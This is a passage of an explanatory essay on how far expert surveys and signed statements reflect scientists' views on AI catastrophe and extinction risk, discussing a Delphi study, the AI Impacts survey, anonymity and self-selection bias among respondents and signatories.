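A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which people see what the others wrote and can then change their answers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts, asking about 24 kinds of risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

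These percentages are higher than the 5 per cent chance of extinction, but they are for a much smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a month and killed nobody could qualify. Readers who miss this difference might think the experts in the Delphi study expect human extinction fairly soon.

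Nearly all the experts (98.9 per cent) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They are therefore better informed about it than most scientists, but their views are a poor guide to what most scientists think. People who dismiss AI risk rarely spend two years working on it, so the panel leaves out many sceptics.

Field's results give some idea of the size of this effect. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics working on AI averaged 3.27, slightly on the side of agreement. Both groups know how AI systems work and differ mainly in what they have chosen to work on. A panel of chemists recruited because they had written about AI risk would probably differ from other chemists in the same way.

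The University College London survey came closer to sampling ordinary scientists. It included people from other sciences who use AI in their research and social scientists who study it. Roughly 230 respondents had jobs that involved AI only slightly or not at all. But O'Donovan and colleagues compare answers by gender, employer and attitude, not by discipline, so their paper doesn't show whether the biologists who responded were more worried than the physicists.

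### Does anonymity make the answers more honest?

Anonymity removes the most obvious reasons for a scientist to hide her opinion, whether she is sceptical or worried. A scientist who thinks the idea of extinction is silly can say so without offending a senior professor who signed the extinction statement. Saeri and colleagues chose anonymous rounds partly because anonymity reduces conformity and the influence of status.

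However, none of these researchers compared named and anonymous answers to the same question, so nobody knows how much difference anonymity makes on this subject. The difference might be large in a department where the topic is embarrassing and close to zero elsewhere. Kestin and Soares also warn that anonymity may not remove all social pressure, since people who have just heard a speaker can feel drawn towards the speaker's view.

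A survey can name its participants without revealing how each one answered. The Delphi study lists many of its experts as co-authors. The AI Impacts paper acknowledges hundreds of participants who agreed to be named, including Bengio and Hendrycks. Readers can therefore find out that Bengio filled in the questionnaire but not what probability he gave.

### Who ignores surveys?

Surveys, like signatures, are subject to self-selection, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers probably did respond more often than others. A few of them wrote to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited.

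There is good evidence that the 5 per cent median didn't arise because people worried about AI were more likely to respond. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, and concern about AI was presumably not why they responded.

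That check covers only people who answered, and 85 per cent didn't. Some declined because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who was among the first to sign the 2015 letter, did not complete the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Another AI researcher ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email.

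If she is right, surveys and signatures miss opposite groups. The Center for AI Safety published the names it considered impressive, so its list has few junior scientists, while a questionnaire with a $50 reward may appeal more to a doctoral student than to a head of department. Signing a statement also doesn't mean a person will answer a survey. Dietterich put his name to a public call for research but wouldn't give an anonymous guess about extinction.

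### Machine learning, the one field with both

Machine learning is the only field with both a substantial number of signatures and a large survey about extinction. The October 2024 copy of the extinction statement labels 310 people as AI scientists. Across all three versions of the question in the AI Impacts survey, about 1,230 people gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

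So even if every researcher who didn't answer the survey thought the danger was negligible, the number of AI researchers who see a substantial risk would still be about four times the number who signed the statement. The list of signatories greatly understates how many AI researchers see such a risk.

If those who answered were typical, about 47 per cent of the 18,459 people invited, or 8,600, would have given 10 per cent or more. The 310 signatories would be less than 4 per cent of that group, even if all of them held this belief and had been invited. This gives an estimate of the share of believers who sign, which can't be calculated from signatures alone. The same share can't be assumed to hold in biology or physics, because the organisers had far better contacts among AI researchers than in other fields.

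Researchers in the survey could also see a risk of extinction and still be optimistic about AI overall. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Such an optimist could sincerely sign the extinction statement, but readers of the list of signatories would probably take her for a pessimist.

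Unlike an anonymous survey, a signed statement shows who endorsed it. In the survey, an answer from Bengio counts the same as one from a student with one conference paper, and readers can't tell whether the researchers who gave high probabilities include any of the people who built the field. The list of signatories doesn't give probabilities, but it shows that Bengio and Hinton publicly endorsed making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction, and journalists can ask them how likely they think extinction is.
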